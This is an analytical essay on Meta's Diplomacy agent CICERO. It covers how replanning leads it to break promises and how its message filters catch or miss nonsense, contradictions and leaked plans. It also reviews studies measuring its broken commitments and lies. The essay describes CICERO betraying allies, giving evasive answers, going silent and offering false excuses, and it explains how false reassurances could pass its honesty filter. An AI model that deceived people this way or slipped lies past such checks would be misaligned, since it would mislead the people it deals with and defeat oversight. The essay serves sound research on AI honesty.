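In one example, CICERO is playing France and has just offered to end its fight with England. If England agrees and promises to leave the English Channel, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw. It then moves its own fleet back to the North Atlantic and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, so it keeps its armies on the coast and sends the fleet against Edinburgh. If England agrees on the condition that CICERO's armies leave Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

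In these cases, the player who received CICERO's offer also caused the change of plan. The more troublesome case involves a third player. Suppose CICERO is England and has promised to support Germany into Sweden. France then writes that it no longer trusts England, and CICERO now expects a French attack on the North Sea. With invented numbers, the choice for the fleet in Norway might look like this:

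| | Support Germany | Return to the North Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score before France writes | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| τ before | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Total before, u + 0.003 log τ | **0.158** | 0.143 |
| Expected score after France writes | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| τ after | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total after | 0.138 | **0.148** |

CICERO's plan contained the support order when it wrote to Germany, so its message matched its plan. But if the new plan stands until the deadline, CICERO's orders won't match what it told Germany.

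Dialogue changes CICERO's orders. Brown and colleagues compared the orders CICERO played in its league games with those it would have played at the start of each turn, before any dialogue. The number of support orders that matched another player's actual move rose from 2.1 per game before dialogue to 2.6 after, compared with an average of 3.5 for the human players. The comparison somewhat favors the later orders, since the other players also chose their moves after talking to CICERO. It also covers only one kind of coordination and doesn't show how often CICERO changed a plan after announcing it.

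The setup for the league games, which had five-minute turns, made this problem slightly worse. So that CICERO could reply fast enough, the team ran its conversation with each player on a separate machine and updated its orders on another. The machines worked independently, and while one was writing to a player, only a message from that player could interrupt it. The machine writing to Germany could therefore finish a promise of support based on a plan that a message from France had already made obsolete. When CICERO sent several messages in a row without receiving any, it also reused its intents instead of replanning after each message.

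### Nothing seems to prompt a correction

England could limit the damage by telling Germany about the new plan. Whether CICERO writes to Germany again depends on its message scheduler, a model that predicts from the board and the dialogue whether a person would send another message. CICERO's intents aren't an input to the scheduler, so a change of plan has no direct effect on it. The team also didn't set it to re-evaluate whether to write to one player when a message arrived from another. So France's message can change what CICERO does to Germany without making CICERO more likely to write to Germany.

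Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a scheduler without access to the intents could fail to send a message that the plan called for, so they added two rules. In the first two years, CICERO tries to write to everyone at the start of each turn. After that, it tries to write to a player at least once in any turn when its initial intent has the two of them helping each other or attacking a common opponent. This second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of the turns after the first two years. Because it uses only the initial intent, it can prompt CICERO to arrange the support for Germany but not to cancel it.

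Neither the paper nor the supplement describes a step that compares a new plan with earlier messages or makes CICERO correct those messages. This omission suggests that CICERO had no such step, and the scheduler's design makes that more plausible. Readers could check the code, which Meta released.

CICERO may still correct itself incidentally. If Germany writes again, the dialogue model receives the new plan along with the old promise, and it learned from people who sometimes announce a change of plan. A promise of support in the conversation should also make the support order more probable under the anchor policy, and so increase the penalty for dropping it. Both effects require the promise to still be in the limited stretch of dialogue that the models receive.

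In one test game, CICERO, playing Austria, asked whether Italy could move a unit from Apulia to Venice, and Italy said it was planning to. CICERO later wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy objected that the move had been CICERO's suggestion. CICERO did not explain the reversal, and after Italy agreed to hold in Venice, it replied that all was well. Brown and colleagues present the exchange as a contradiction that the filters missed. They don't say whether the plan had changed between the two messages, but replanning could produce this kind of contradiction.

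Andrew Goff, who could see CICERO's plans during development, wrote on Reddit as MetaAI_Official that CICERO "only ever" lied "by accident", meaning that its messages matched its plan when it sent them but the plan later changed. CICERO's design supports this explanation in the usual case. Park and colleagues argue that it can't explain one game, in which CICERO planned with Germany to betray England and only then allied with England. Whether an unannounced change of plan is itself deceptive depends on more than how the planner works.

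### What the planner leaves out

CICERO's planner considers dialogue only for its effect on players' actions in the current turn. Brown and colleagues state that CICERO did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. So when the planner compares supporting Germany with moving to the North Sea, it does not account for the chance that Germany will stop believing CICERO's promises.

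One reason for this is that the value network estimates final scores from the board and recent orders, without any dialogue, because simulating conversations during self-play would have taken an extremely large amount of computation. The network may learn that players who were just attacked tend to hit back, since attacks appear in the orders. But it can't distinguish a player who moved to the North Sea after promising Germany support from one who made the same move without promising anything. On the next turn, after CICERO has already broken the promise, an angry message from Germany will change the anchor policy and CICERO's prediction of what Germany will do.

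When Meta announced CICERO, it wrote that the agent can deduce that it will need a particular player's support later in the game and craft a strategy to win that player's favor. This is hard to reconcile with the limits described in the paper. In one published exchange, CICERO, playing Austria, discusses a multi-turn campaign against Turkey with Italy. But the planner supplied only the current turn's orders for that conversation, and the dialogue model had learned the rest from people.

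## Which bad messages do CICERO's filters stop, and which get through?

CICERO's dialogue model writes candidate messages from a plan, but a candidate may mention a move that never happened, promise an order that isn't in the plan, or warn Germany of an attack that CICERO is preparing against it. Message filters reject such candidates before anyone receives them. In the Meta team's own tests, the filters caught most of the nonsensical messages and about two-thirds of those that contradicted the plan, but they also rejected many good messages.

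The team had reason to make the filters strict, because one absurd message could lose CICERO an ally and Brown and colleagues report that it sent an average of 128 messages per game. Bad messages also tend to lead to more, because the dialogue model takes its own earlier messages as input and produces similar ones.

### Sixteen tests for nonsense

The team trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from nonsense. They made the nonsense by damaging real messages from webDiplomacy or having weak language models write bad ones. Each classifier started from a BART-large model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue and learned from particular kinds of damage.

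| Kind of fake | How the team made it | Classifiers | Share of messages each flagged in live games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | Swapped a country or place for another | 3 | 0.8–5.5% |
| Non sequitur | Removed one to three earlier messages, so the reply no longer follows | 1 | 1.2% |
| Refilled words | Hid half the message and had a model guess the missing words | 8 | 9.5–19.7% |
| Weak message | Had a model write a message with little context | 1 | 18.1% |
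| Weak reason | Had that model finish phrases such as "I moved to the English Channel because" | 1 | 18.8% |
| Wrong number | Refilled messages that contain numbers | 1 | 4.8% |
| Wrong negation | Refilled messages with words such as "can't" or "won't" | 1 | 7.6% |

The refilled messages are the most useful of these because they resemble the mistakes the dialogue model tends to make. The model that filled in the missing words had no access to the board or the conversation, so it might turn "I'll support your fleet into Sweden" into "I'll support your army into Munich", which is fluent and sounds like Diplomacy but is wrong for this game. Numbers and reasons had their own classifiers because the dialogue model was bad at both. For example, it often miscounted units or territories by one or two.

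Each of CICERO's 16 classifiers estimates the probability that a message is nonsense, and CICERO rejects the message if any estimate exceeds that classifier's threshold. This helps because a classifier that is good at noticing wrong numbers may miss a wrong country, but it also means that false alarms add up. In live games, each classifier flagged 11% of messages on average, and together they flagged 53%. The individual rates sum to 182%, so three or four classifiers flagged each rejected message on average.

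To set the thresholds, the team had experts label messages from 11 games that CICERO had played against people during development. The tuning set contained 1,448 messages, and the experts judged 348 of them to be nonsense. With these thresholds, the classifiers caught 90.2% of the nonsense and flagged 63.19% of all messages. At that rate, the dialogue model has to write an average of 2.72 messages to get one through.

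The team picked those thresholds because they did well on the tuning set, so the 90.2% is probably optimistic. Brown and colleagues report that on a separate evaluation set of 362 messages, the classifiers detected 83% of the 96 nonsense messages, catching about 80 and missing about 16.

The tuning figures imply that the classifiers flagged about 915 messages, of which 314 were nonsense and 601 were sensible. So they rejected more than half of the sensible messages, and about two in every three rejections were mistakes. Of the 533 messages that passed, 34 were nonsense, or 6%. At that rate, a game of 128 messages would include about eight nonsense messages, or about fourteen if the classifiers catch only 83% of nonsense. These numbers are rough, since the mix of messages in the league may have been different and other filters would have removed some of the nonsense that the classifiers missed.

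Rejecting a good message does little harm if the dialogue model can write another, but the replacement may be less informative. A message that sets out four orders has four chances to be wrong, while "Ok" is almost never nonsense, so a strict filter could leave CICERO with only pleasantries. The team checked for this and found that the filters shortened the median test message by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. The surviving messages also still mentioned units, places and numbers. These results are fairly reassuring, though neither measure shows how many complete proposals survived.

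Twelve of the 16 classifiers also receive the intent as input, so they may catch some messages that contradict the plan. During training, each damaged message is paired with the intent of the original human message, and it often names orders that aren't in that intent. If England plans to support Germany into Sweden and the candidate message offers support into Denmark, these classifiers could flag it. Brown and colleagues don't report how many contradictions these classifiers caught.

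The filters seem less well prepared to catch messages that contradict earlier ones. Meta says the filters keep CICERO's dialogue consistent with its previous messages, but admits that they are "not perfect" and gives the exchange about Venice as an example. Most of the classifiers received the conversation as input, but the team made none of the fake messages specifically by reversing something the sender had said earlier. Changing a negation would sometimes have that effect, though.

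The team's simulated games don't show whether the nonsense filters helped CICERO win. Against six imitation agents, CICERO averaged 35.8% of the score with these filters off and 32.0% with them on. As in the test of intents, the version without the filters had an advantage because it sent more messages. Nonsense would presumably hurt CICERO more against people than against imitation agents.

A set of simple rules handled the remaining oddities. In a sample of 1,330 raw messages from live games, the rules rejected about 15%:

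- 10.0% were too short. CICERO may not open a turn's conversation with fewer than 20 characters, or send two such messages in a row to the same player.
- 3.8% repeated an earlier message from the same turn word for word.
- 0.8% contained one of about 100 words and phrases linked to things CICERO could not know about, such as "timezone" and "internet". This rule would stop CICERO from blaming a missing support order on its internet connection.
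- 0.3% were offensive or rude. The team started from an existing list of offensive words and added insults common in Diplomacy games, since off-the-shelf classifiers don't suit a game in which "Let's attack France" is acceptable.
- 1.1% had formatting faults or other problems.

### A test for contradicting the plan

The nonsense classifiers ask whether a message resembles something a person would write in the situation. A second filter, which the team calls intent correspondence, tests whether the message makes CICERO's planned action look less likely. It uses the dialogue-conditional action model. Let a be the action CICERO plans for the current turn, D the conversation so far and m the candidate message. The filter calculates

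Δ = P(a | D, m) − P(a | D)

and rejects the message if Δ is below −0.005.

Suppose CICERO is England and plans to support Germany into Sweden. Before it writes anything, the model gives this action a probability of 30%. If England writes "I'll support you into Sweden", the probability might rise to 50%, and the message passes. If England writes "I think I'll stay put in Norway", the probability might fall to 10%, and the filter rejects the message. But the filter also rejects a message that lowers the probability only to 29%, which a harmless remark about Italy could easily do.

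The team tested the filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of CICERO played against people. Experts found only 20 messages that contradicted the intent. The filter's AUC was 78%, meaning it scored a randomly chosen contradictory message worse than a randomly chosen sound one 78% of the time. At the chosen threshold, the filter caught 13 of the 20 contradictions (65%) and let 7 through.

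The supplement says that the filter also removed 24% of the sound messages, or about 238 of 993. The main paper says that it removed 24% of all messages, which would be 243 messages, 230 of them sound. Either way, the filter rejected about 18 sound messages for each contradiction it caught. In live games, it rejected 18.78% of the messages the model generated.

The main paper calls the 1,013 messages a test set, but according to the supplement, the team used them to choose the threshold, so the 65% rate may be too high. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 contradictions. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

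The number of contradictions that reached other players also depends on how often the dialogue model wrote them. The rate was 2% in these five games and 7% (9 of 126) in the team's comparison of dialogue models, though that comparison used hand-picked positions. The table applies the filter's test figures to 1,000 candidate messages at each rate.

| | If 2% contradict the plan | If 7% contradict the plan |
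|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written | 20 | 71 |
| Contradictions caught | 13 | 46 |
| Contradictions that pass | 7 | 25 |
| Sound messages rejected | 235 | 223 |
| Contradictions among messages that pass | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Contradictions in a game of 128 messages | about 1 | about 4 |

The filter roughly halves the rate of contradictions, leaving one to four per game, though the nonsense classifiers may catch some of these. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the main paper that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a forum analysis of the project, quotes team member Mike Lewis as writing that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", which describes the behavior the team intended.

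The filter rejected many sound messages, but this may have done less harm than one would expect from their number. A Diplomacy expert reviewed the messages from five games that CICERO played against itself. Most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but the expert considered them poor dialogue or "generic waffle" and thought the result was better without them.

The filter also can't check every claim, because it tests only the sender's own action for the current turn. If England promises to help Germany next spring, or says that France is about to attack, the filter has nothing to compare the claim with. It can reject such a message only if the claim makes England's current orders look less likely.

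Surprise attacks are a more serious problem. If the action model gives CICERO's planned action a probability of only 0.3%, no message can lower it by 0.5 percentage points, so no message can fail the test. Well-planned surprise attacks get low probabilities, but CICERO will still choose one if it gains enough by it. It could then assure the victim that nothing is coming, and the filter would let the message through. This assumes that the threshold applies to the difference in probability, as the supplement's description suggests. A test based on the ratio of the two probabilities would not have this problem.

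Even when the planned attack is more probable, a false promise may not change the action model's prediction much, because the model learned from games in which players promised peace and then attacked. In positions where people often do this, "I won't touch Denmark" lowers the predicted probability of an attack on Denmark too little for the filter to detect the contradiction.

### A test for giving too much away

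When CICERO plans to attack the player it is writing to, a message that fits the plan may reveal what the victim should defend. Brown and colleagues call this information leakage and compare it to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who honestly announces "rock" will lose. They built a third filter to estimate how much each message would hurt CICERO's position.

Suppose CICERO is England and plans to move its fleet from the North Sea into Denmark, which Germany owns. For each candidate message to Germany, CICERO works out what would happen if it sent it:

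1. It adds the message to the conversation and recalculates the anchor policy, its first guess at what people would do.
2. It runs piKL again for England and Germany, which gives a new prediction of Germany's orders.
3. It calculates England's expected score if England moves to Denmark as planned and Germany plays according to the new prediction.

The third number is the message's value. If the message warns Germany, the prediction has Germany defending Denmark more often, and the value falls.

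Because of this procedure, a message can gain value only by changing what the recipient is likely to do. A single network trained to predict scores directly from messages might instead learn, say, that winning players tend to be cheerful, and then give cheerful messages higher scores. The second step also gives little value to unrealistic requests, such as asking Germany to abandon Berlin for nothing, because piKL predicts that Germany will refuse. CICERO's simulated Germany responds only to what the message suggests, not to CICERO's plan, because the real Germany can't see the plan.

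CICERO applies the filter only when the choice of message seems to matter. It samples eight candidates and compares the best with the worst. The filter applies if their values differ by at least 0.007, which is about 5% of an average player's score, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The second condition lets a smaller difference trigger the filter when CICERO is losing. If its expected score is 0.03, a difference of 0.003 is enough. The team set these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it does, CICERO discards the three worst candidates and picks one of the other five at random.

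The team chose this over sending the best candidate because they wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. But leaks can still get through. If five of the eight candidates reveal the attack, the filter removes three of them, and CICERO has a 40% chance of sending one of the other two. If all eight reveal it about equally clearly, their values are similar and the filter doesn't apply.

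To test the filter, Diplomacy experts compared rejected messages with accepted ones in 127 scenarios. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, a modest improvement over the 50% expected by chance. The test measured experts' opinions of the messages, not whether the filter led to fewer failed attacks.

*Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (2023) cites CICERO's filtering as a way to protect an agent's strategic intentions, and its own system also checks for leaked secrets after generating a response. CICERO, however, has no list of secrets and judges a leak only by how much it is expected to hurt CICERO's position. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) applies CICERO's value function to requests from other players. For example, when Austria asks Italy for a particular support order, the method uses the estimated value of the possible moves to judge whether the request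 is deceptive.

### Honesty against discretion

When CICERO plans to cooperate, its two strategic filters favour the same messages. If it is playing England and tells Germany that it will support the attack on Sweden, the message makes that support look more likely and makes Germany more likely to attack. When CICERO plans an attack, the filters conflict, because the intent filter favours messages that make the attack look likely, while the value filter rejects messages that let the victim prepare for it.

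The table shows three messages England might send to Germany before attacking Denmark. The numbers are invented. The probability of the planned action is 10% before England writes, and the value filter compares these messages with five others whose values lie between 0.150 and 0.160.

| England's message | Probability of the planned action afterwards | England's expected score | Intent filter | Value filter |
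|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm taking Denmark this turn." | 70% | 0.140 | Passes | Rejects |
| "I'm off to Belgium, so Denmark is safe." | 3% | 0.165 | Rejects | Passes |
| "Has France said anything to you?" | 10% | 0.158 | Passes | Passes |

The confession and the lie each fail a different filter. The question about France passes both because it neither announces the attack nor denies it. Together, the filters therefore make CICERO more likely to be evasive when it is about to attack someone. For example, CICERO asked Russia about an army in Norway without mentioning the fleet bound for the Barents Sea, which is the kind of message that can pass both filters.

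The value filter does not test for honesty. In the table, the lie has the highest value because it persuades Germany to leave Denmark open. The intent filter missed 7 of the 20 contradictions in the test. If it misses a lie like this one, the value filter won't catch it and may remove an honest alternative instead. The sources don't show how often this happened. The expert who reviewed the five self-play games found no case where the intent filter blocked a contradiction that would have helped CICERO, which suggests that the dialogue model seldom wrote useful lies.

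Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy expert on the team, thinks leaks did little harm. He told Vice that CICERO performed better when it was truthful, even if it "just straight out said it was attacking". The argument is that a player who admits to an attack becomes more believable when promising not to attack. The victim also can't make much use of the details, since an enemy's account of its own moves might be a bluff or a double bluff.

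If Goff is right, the value filter addressed a minor problem. But CICERO's planner did not model how a message affects trust over the rest of a game, so the filter accounted only for the immediate harm to CICERO from warning the victim, not for the benefit that Goff describes. The published results include no games in which the team switched off only the value filter, so they don't settle the question. Goff also said that CICERO "learned on its own" not to volunteer information. That is hard to reconcile with the team having built a filter partly for this purpose, although CICERO may have picked up some discretion from human players, who rarely announce their attacks.

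CICERO can also avoid a difficult conversation by not writing. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* suggests that this happens when the filters reject every candidate. Brown and colleagues don't describe what CICERO does in that case, but the rejection rates are high enough for it to occur. If the nonsense and intent filters worked independently at their live rates, they would reject about 62% of candidates, and they would reject eight in a row about 2% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because candidates written from the same awkward plan are likely to share faults.

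### No filter checks the final orders

All of these filters check messages after CICERO writes them but before it sends them. Filtering is the fourth and last step in Meta's outline of how CICERO produces a message. CICERO keeps replanning afterward, so its final orders don't exist yet, and the intent filter can compare a message only with the plan CICERO based it on.

CICERO's filters don't recheck England's promise to Germany if a later message from France changes England's plan. In the league games, a separate machine generated the messages to each player, so the filter may have tested some promises against plans that were already out of date.

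Catching this would require a different check that runs when the plan changes or the deadline arrives. It would compare the new orders with the messages CICERO has already sent, then either restore the promised order or write to Germany. The supplement lists CICERO's models and what each does, and none performs this check.

The intent behind each message is an explicit list of orders, which gave the team part of what such a check would need. CICERO could have stored that list and compared it with its final orders. But an intent covers all of a player's units and a message may mention only one, so this comparison would have raised many false alarms. To know whether England had broken its word to Germany, the software would also have to work out which orders England had told Germany about.

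So even perfect filters would have prevented only mismatches between a message and CICERO's plan at the time it sent the message. They would not have stopped CICERO from later changing its plan and submitting orders that didn't match what it had said. In the Reddit session, a team member posting as MetaAI_Official wrote that CICERO "doesn't always follow through" on what it has discussed. CICERO never compared the moves in its messages with the orders it submitted, but Wongkamjan and colleagues did.

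## How often did CICERO break commitments in games against people?

CICERO sent 6,960 messages to people in the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organised, and their software flagged 53 of them (0.76%) as promises of an order that CICERO then didn't give. It flagged messages between people about twice as often. Roughly half of the 53 flags are probably false alarms, and the software could check only promises about particular orders. The players, however, marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies.

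### Twenty-four games with a known bot

Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and copies of CICERO played the other countries. A game usually lasted 14 movement turns, with ten minutes to talk in each. Across all games, people filled 69 seats and sent 7,395 messages, while CICERO filled 99 seats and sent 20,270.

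Meta had asked CICERO's opponents only afterwards whether they suspected a computer. In these games, the players knew from the start that a bot was present, and they guessed which countries it was playing. Their guesses had an average F-score of 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 by the end of the game, where 1 means a player found every bot and accused no people. So most players had a fair idea of whom they were talking to for much of each game, but CICERO still won 20 of the 24 games.

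Before each round of talks, people entered the orders they planned to give, and the software logged CICERO's plan. People then marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. This method came from *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), in which players were told that a lie is typically something the speaker knows to be false and says to deceive. Wongkamjan and colleagues let players use the label more loosely, such as for hedging about an alliance.

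The researchers used the recorded plans to measure persuasion, at which people did better than CICERO, but not to count broken commitments. Their rates of broken commitments therefore cover moves that didn't match earlier messages, but can't show whether CICERO's messages matched its plan when it wrote them.

### From a sentence to an order

To compare 27,665 messages with the orders that followed, the researchers used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) to identify promises automatically. AMR turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning. In the graph for "I'm moving Sweden to Norway", a node for moving links to the mover, the starting point and the destination. Another sentence with the same meaning should produce the same graph.

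The parser, a language model already trained on general AMR data, scored only 22.8 out of 100 on Diplomacy messages using SMATCH, a measure of how closely two graphs overlap. Training it on hand-annotated Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9. Telling it who was writing to whom, replacing pronouns with country names and spelling out abbreviated province names raised the score to 66.6. At that level, the parser still made enough errors that it could misread a promise.

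The software then looked for each promised order among the orders the player submitted. If player i tells player j that it will give the order a, and A is the action that i submits, then

BC(a, A) = 1 if a ∉ A, and 0 if a ∈ A

Suppose Germany tells England that its fleet in the Skagerrak will move to Sweden. The promised order a is "F SKA – SWE". If Germany sends the fleet to attack England in Norway, A contains "F SKA – NWY" instead of a, so BC is 1. If Germany orders the move to Sweden, BC is 0, even if another unit blocks it.

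Agreements were harder to read because the reply might not state the order. If Germany replies "Sure" to England's proposal, only England's message contains the order. The software looked back only one message to find it, and the parser sometimes made up an order when the reply was this short.

Conditional promises also caused errors. In one game, Turkey offered to cooperate if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy replied, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged". The parser interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia. Italy had made no such promise, but when it didn't move there, the software recorded a broken commitment.

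### The rates, before and after correcting for errors

To find out how common such errors were, Wongkamjan and colleagues had Diplomacy experts check 4,792 messages. The experts judged 28 to be lies. The software had flagged 20 of these, a recall of 0.71. It had also flagged 19 messages the experts considered honest, so 20 of its 39 flags were correct, a precision of 0.51.

False alarms make up a larger share of the flagged messages for a group that rarely breaks its word, so halving every reported rate would not correct for the low precision. False alarms come from honest messages, and nearly all messages are honest. The software wrongly flagged 19 of 4,764 honest messages, or 0.4%, and a group will collect false alarms at about that rate even if it rarely breaks its word. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about harmful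 posts online, where false positives dominate the error when the posts being counted are rare.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a standard correction to this problem:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of messages flagged, q₁ is the share of real cases that the software flags (20/28) and q₀ is the share of honest messages that it does not flag (4,745/4,764). For CICERO's messages to people, the formula gives (0.0076 + 0.9960 − 1) / (0.9960 + 0.7143 − 1), or about 0.51%. The last two columns of the table show the corrected figures for all four groups.

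| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Reported rate | Flags likely to be false | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 28 | 0.51% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% | 53 | 0.25% |
| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 20 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 9 | 1.6% |

(The message counts in the table add up to 41 more than the study's total, which is too few to matter.)

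The correction lowers CICERO's rates but barely changes the human ones, because missed cases and false alarms roughly cancel out among people's messages. People broke commitments to other people twice as often as CICERO did by the reported figures, and about three times as often by the corrected ones. The corrected rates are very uncertain because recall was estimated from only 28 lies. By Lee and colleagues' method, the 95% interval is about 0.1% to 1.0% for CICERO's messages to people and 0.9% to 2.7% for messages between people. These intervals treat messages as independent, although a few treacherous players could account for many of the broken promises. The difference between how often people broke commitments to CICERO (1.2%) and to one another (1.5%) is smaller and could easily be due to chance.

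The correction also assumes that the parser is equally accurate for CICERO and for people. If people write in a less orderly way, the parser may misread them more often. But false alarms would have to be about three times as common in messages between people as in CICERO's for the two corrected rates to be equal. The experts' labels, which don't depend on the parser, also suggest a lower rate for CICERO. In a sample from four games, the experts judged 16 of the 1,611 messages that people sent (1.0%) to be lies. If the 4,792 messages in the accuracy check came from the same four games, as their number suggests, then CICERO sent the other 3,181 and accounted for 12 of the 28 lies, a rate of 0.4%.

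Another problem is that the rate is calculated over all messages, so messages like "How are you today?" lower it even though they can't break a commitment. CICERO sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, and people sent about 107. Counted per seat, the software flagged 1.3 broken commitments for CICERO and 1.4 for people. After the correction, the figures are about 0.7 and 1.4. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report how many promises each side made, so readers can't calculate from their figures what share of its promises CICERO broke.

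Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with May's remark that CICERO's messages didn't reflect what it was doing. CICERO usually gave the orders it had announced clearly enough for the parser to read. The remark may be more accurate about the rest of what CICERO said.

### Promises that no order can break

The software could not check much of what CICERO said. In one game, CICERO, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a human playing Italy. Italy replied "Of course!" and said it was open to working together against Austria as long as Turkey didn't build too many fleets. Italy was deceiving CICERO, but the software had nothing to compare with Italy's moves because the reply didn't promise any particular order.

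The software can also miss a broken promise when the agreement is spread over several messages, because it looks back only one message. In another game, France and Germany discussed at length how to coordinate their moves and agreed to keep their units out of the provinces along their border. Germany then moved into one of them, the Ruhr. A human reader can easily see the betrayal, but the software missed it.

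Many of the lies people tell in Diplomacy are not about moves. *Should I Trust You?*, a later study by some of the same researchers, sorts by type the 842 lies that players admitted in Peskov and colleagues' twelve human-only games. Only 286, about a third, concerned moves. Others included false excuses, feigned loyalty and withheld information. The study's lie detector also relied on parsed orders, and it missed 61 of the 80 lies in a test set. The parser had found no order in 41 of those 61.

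CICERO may have misled people in similar ways. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, says it often stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them. It also sometimes went quiet when an ally rejected its plan and proposed a worse one. On the next turn, it quite often wrote something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and added that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from people, who often say such things after a silence. Players tended to accept the excuse the first time.

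The software would have flagged neither behavior, because the silence breaks no promise and the excuse is about the previous turn. Zijlstra attributes the silence to the filter that rejects strategically harmful messages. This doesn't quite fit the published design, in which that filter discards only three of eight candidate messages, though other filters may have rejected the rest. The account describes CICERO's play in general, and Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report how often either behavior occurred in their games.

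### The lies people admitted

People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 of them to CICERO and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all 7,395 messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. It looks as if people lied to CICERO six times as often. But people also sent CICERO more than twice as many messages, because it played most of the countries. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives a better comparison:

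| Recipient | Admitted lies | Share of all human messages | Messages to this recipient | Share of those messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 273 | 3.7% | 5,151 | 5.3% |
| People | 45 | 0.6% | 2,276 | 2.0% |

People still lied to CICERO more often, but by a factor of 2.7 rather than 6. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players did so because they believed CICERO doesn't hold grudges. USC Viterbi reports that people lied to CICERO more once they had recognised it as an AI. The published figures don't establish either claim, because they are totals for the whole study and don't separate messages sent before a player identified CICERO from those sent after.

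In Peskov and colleagues' human-only games, players marked about 5% of their messages as lies, which is close to the 5.3% rate in messages people sent to CICERO. By that standard, people lied to CICERO about as often as they usually lie to one another, and were unusually honest with the few other people in their games. They may have felt some solidarity against the bots. But Peskov and colleagues' games could last a month and offered a $10 bonus for the most successful lies, so the two settings differ in more than the presence of a bot.

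Admitted lies and broken commitments rarely overlapped. In the sample of 1,611 human messages, the senders marked 75 as lies, and the experts agreed about only 3 of them. The experts found another 13 lies that the senders had not marked. For example, when Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear, France answered "Yes, we can do that", marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. France may have changed its mind after sending the message, or may not have been candid with the researchers. The experts could not tell which from the broken promise alone. They could also easily overlook a lie that left no trace in the orders, which is probably why they agreed with so few of the senders' labels. A recall of 0.71 therefore means that the software found 71% of the lies that experts could see, and they probably missed many others.

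### Why did players suspect CICERO so often?

People marked 1,005 of the 6,960 messages they received from CICERO as lies (14.4%), compared with 162 of the 2,276 from other people (7.1%). A typical player received about 101 messages from CICERO over a game and marked 15 of them as lies, while the software flagged fewer than one.

Most of these suspicions were probably wrong. Of the 162 messages between people that recipients suspected, only 5 were among the 45 that senders admitted were lies. Experts also reviewed 1,868 messages that people had received in the four sampled games. They judged 5 of the 289 suspected messages to be lies, and 7 of the 1,579 trusted ones. Suspected messages were therefore about four times as likely to be lies (1.7% against 0.4%), but this comparison rests on only 12 lies.

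This still doesn't explain why players suspected CICERO twice as often as they suspected people. CICERO may have deceived them in ways that neither the software nor the experts could detect, such as false excuses and insincere talk of alliances. Researchers could label the surviving messages for this kind of deception, but CICERO did not mark its own lies as people did. Its logged plans would only help researchers check claims about its own moves.

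Players may also distrust machines. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants trusted another person 73% of the time and an AI 62% of the time. But conversation may remove this distrust. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner. When the players could chat before every round, they cooperated with an AI at least as often as with another person. However, that AI rarely cheated first, whereas CICERO was competing against every other player. Anwar and Georgalos also cite earlier work in which people were less likely to believe a promise written by an AI, even though overall trust was about the same.

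The Diplomacy data could provide quite a good test of whether distrust of machines explains the suspicion of CICERO. Players guessed who the bots were as the game went on, so researchers could compare the messages of CICEROs that a player had identified with those of CICEROs the player took for people. If distrust of machines is the cause, the CICEROs taken for people should have drawn much less suspicion. Researchers could also check whether people drew more suspicion when others mistook them for bots. Wongkamjan and colleagues publish neither comparison. Players suspected other people more often than in Peskov and colleagues' human-only games (7.1% of messages against about 4%), which would make sense if knowing about the bot made everyone warier.

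CICERO may often have sent messages that made no sense, which players then marked as lies. Meta's tests of its filters imply that at least 6% of the messages that passed the nonsense classifiers were still nonsense. Suspicion of CICERO was 7.3 percentage points higher than suspicion of people, so nonsense could account for most of the gap. In 45% of the 42 responses to the post-game survey, players agreed that human players had communicated transparently, compared with 17% for the AI players. Confusing messages would produce that result as readily as dishonest ones. Experts could test this explanation by marking the nonsense in CICERO's messages and checking whether players suspected it more than the rest.

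CICERO's success may also have hurt its reputation. It won most of the games, so it must have taken many centres from the people judging its honesty. A player who has just lost Denmark is likely to doubt the attacker's next message, even if the attacker never promised to stay out. The researchers recorded every order, so they could measure whether players became more suspicious of a sender after that sender's first attack. If they did, and became just as suspicious of human attackers, then they were reacting to the attacks and not to anything particular about CICERO's promises.

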